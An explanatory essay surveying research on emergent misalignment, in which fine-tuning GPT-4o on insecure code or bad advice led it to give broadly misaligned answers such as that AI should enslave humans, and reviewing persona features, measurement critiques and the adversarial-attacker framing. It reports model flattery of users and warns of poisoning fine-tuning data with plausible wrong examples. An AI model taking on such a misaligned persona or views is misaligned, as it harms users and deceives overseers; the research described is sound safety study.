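Developers often fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on a small dataset for a particular job. Someone thinking in terms of distribution shift would expect the model's behavior to change most on inputs similar to that dataset. They would expect a model trained to write insecure code to write more insecure code, and any decline in its other answers to be mostly a loss of competence.

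In February 2025 Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the version of the study later published in *Nature*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, while the original model gave none.

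The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the rate was 5.9 per cent on a larger set of questions. The researchers found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. Models' descriptions of themselves are often poor predictors, but the team ran a useful test after the fine-tuned model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40.

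The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the fine-tuned model refused harmful requests much more often than a jailbroken model did, which it should not have done if fine-tuning had merely weakened its safety training. It also gave more malicious answers to innocent questions. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested, as Marks and colleagues note.

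Before publication, the team described various possible results to AI safety researchers and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. Their ratings are evidence that specialists had not expected the effect, but they do not show how the specialists had reasoned. If some of them thought of models as learned characters, that view had not led them to expect the effect either.

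### Persona features

The idea of a learned character did help explain the result afterwards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Bad advice in any of the subjects produced broad misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers in several subjects had the same effect, and some of these models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

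To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal numbers into features, many of which people can interpret. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened them.

The feature with the greatest effect was most active on speech by morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less so. Several of the other strongest features concerned sarcasm. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning strengthens whichever personas from pretraining make the bad answers more likely. Those personas also have other habits, so the model's behaviour changes on unrelated questions too.

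The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, the feature became more active once 5 per cent of the data was bad. The usual test detected no misalignment until the share of bad data reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The idea of a persona came from thinking about characters, but the researchers had to look inside the model to measure it.

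Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, give misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Only a fifth of the features they selected could cause misalignment, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

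They also searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on those stories did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same material did. So a villainous character in the training text is not enough to reliably cause misalignment. The form or phrasing of the text also matters, which human psychology would not predict.

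### How much of the effect is distribution shift?

Some of the misalignment may come from unusual training data of any kind. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet-related themes, 4.5 per cent did. They argue that studies of emergent misalignment should treat such rates as a baseline. (A defender of the persona account could reply that strange tastes also suggest a strange character.)

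The measured rates also depend on how answers are scored. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judge models and slightly different cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to repair misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. Wang and colleagues also reported a quick repair, after 35 small training steps on secure code, so similar checks would be useful there.

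A single misalignment rate can also obscure which behaviours have changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours in eight open models after training on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates often differed in which behaviours had changed, so calling them all "evil" would be little help in predicting how any one of them would behave. Larger models were not clearly more susceptible, although Quanta Magazine had reported weaker effects in OpenAI's smaller models.

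Technical measurements may eventually give more specific forecasts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer who knew only that the model had learned a bad persona would not know which questions to worry about.

### The attacker who adapts

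Proponents of the adversarial-ML framing can reply that it also supplied the standard that exposed several of these errors. Security researchers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a defence works and will change tactics to defeat it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, researchers had by 2018 used attacks adapted to the defences to show that 18 classifier defences were weaker than their developers had reported. Nicholas Carlini took part in that work and later in the attacks on the 12 language model defences.

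Nasr and colleagues argue that the testing of language model defences had fallen behind the standards of image research a decade earlier. On this view, developers who relied on fixed collections of attacks had ignored the main lesson of adversarial machine learning. Image research had already shown that training against a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones. Researchers made models meaningfully robust only by generating fresh attacks throughout training, and even then only against the kinds of attack used.

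The reply is convincing for jailbreaks and prompt injection but applies less well to the other cases. GPT-4o flattered its users without being attacked, and Betley and colleagues were not trying to create a malicious model. An adaptive attacker needs a goal, and in both cases people recognised the failure only after it had happened.

An attacker who knows about emergent misalignment could try to cause it. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could slip plausible but incorrect examples into a company's fine-tuning data. The company would test for this only if it suspected that fine-tuning a model on bad car repair advice can change how it answers a question about ruling the world.
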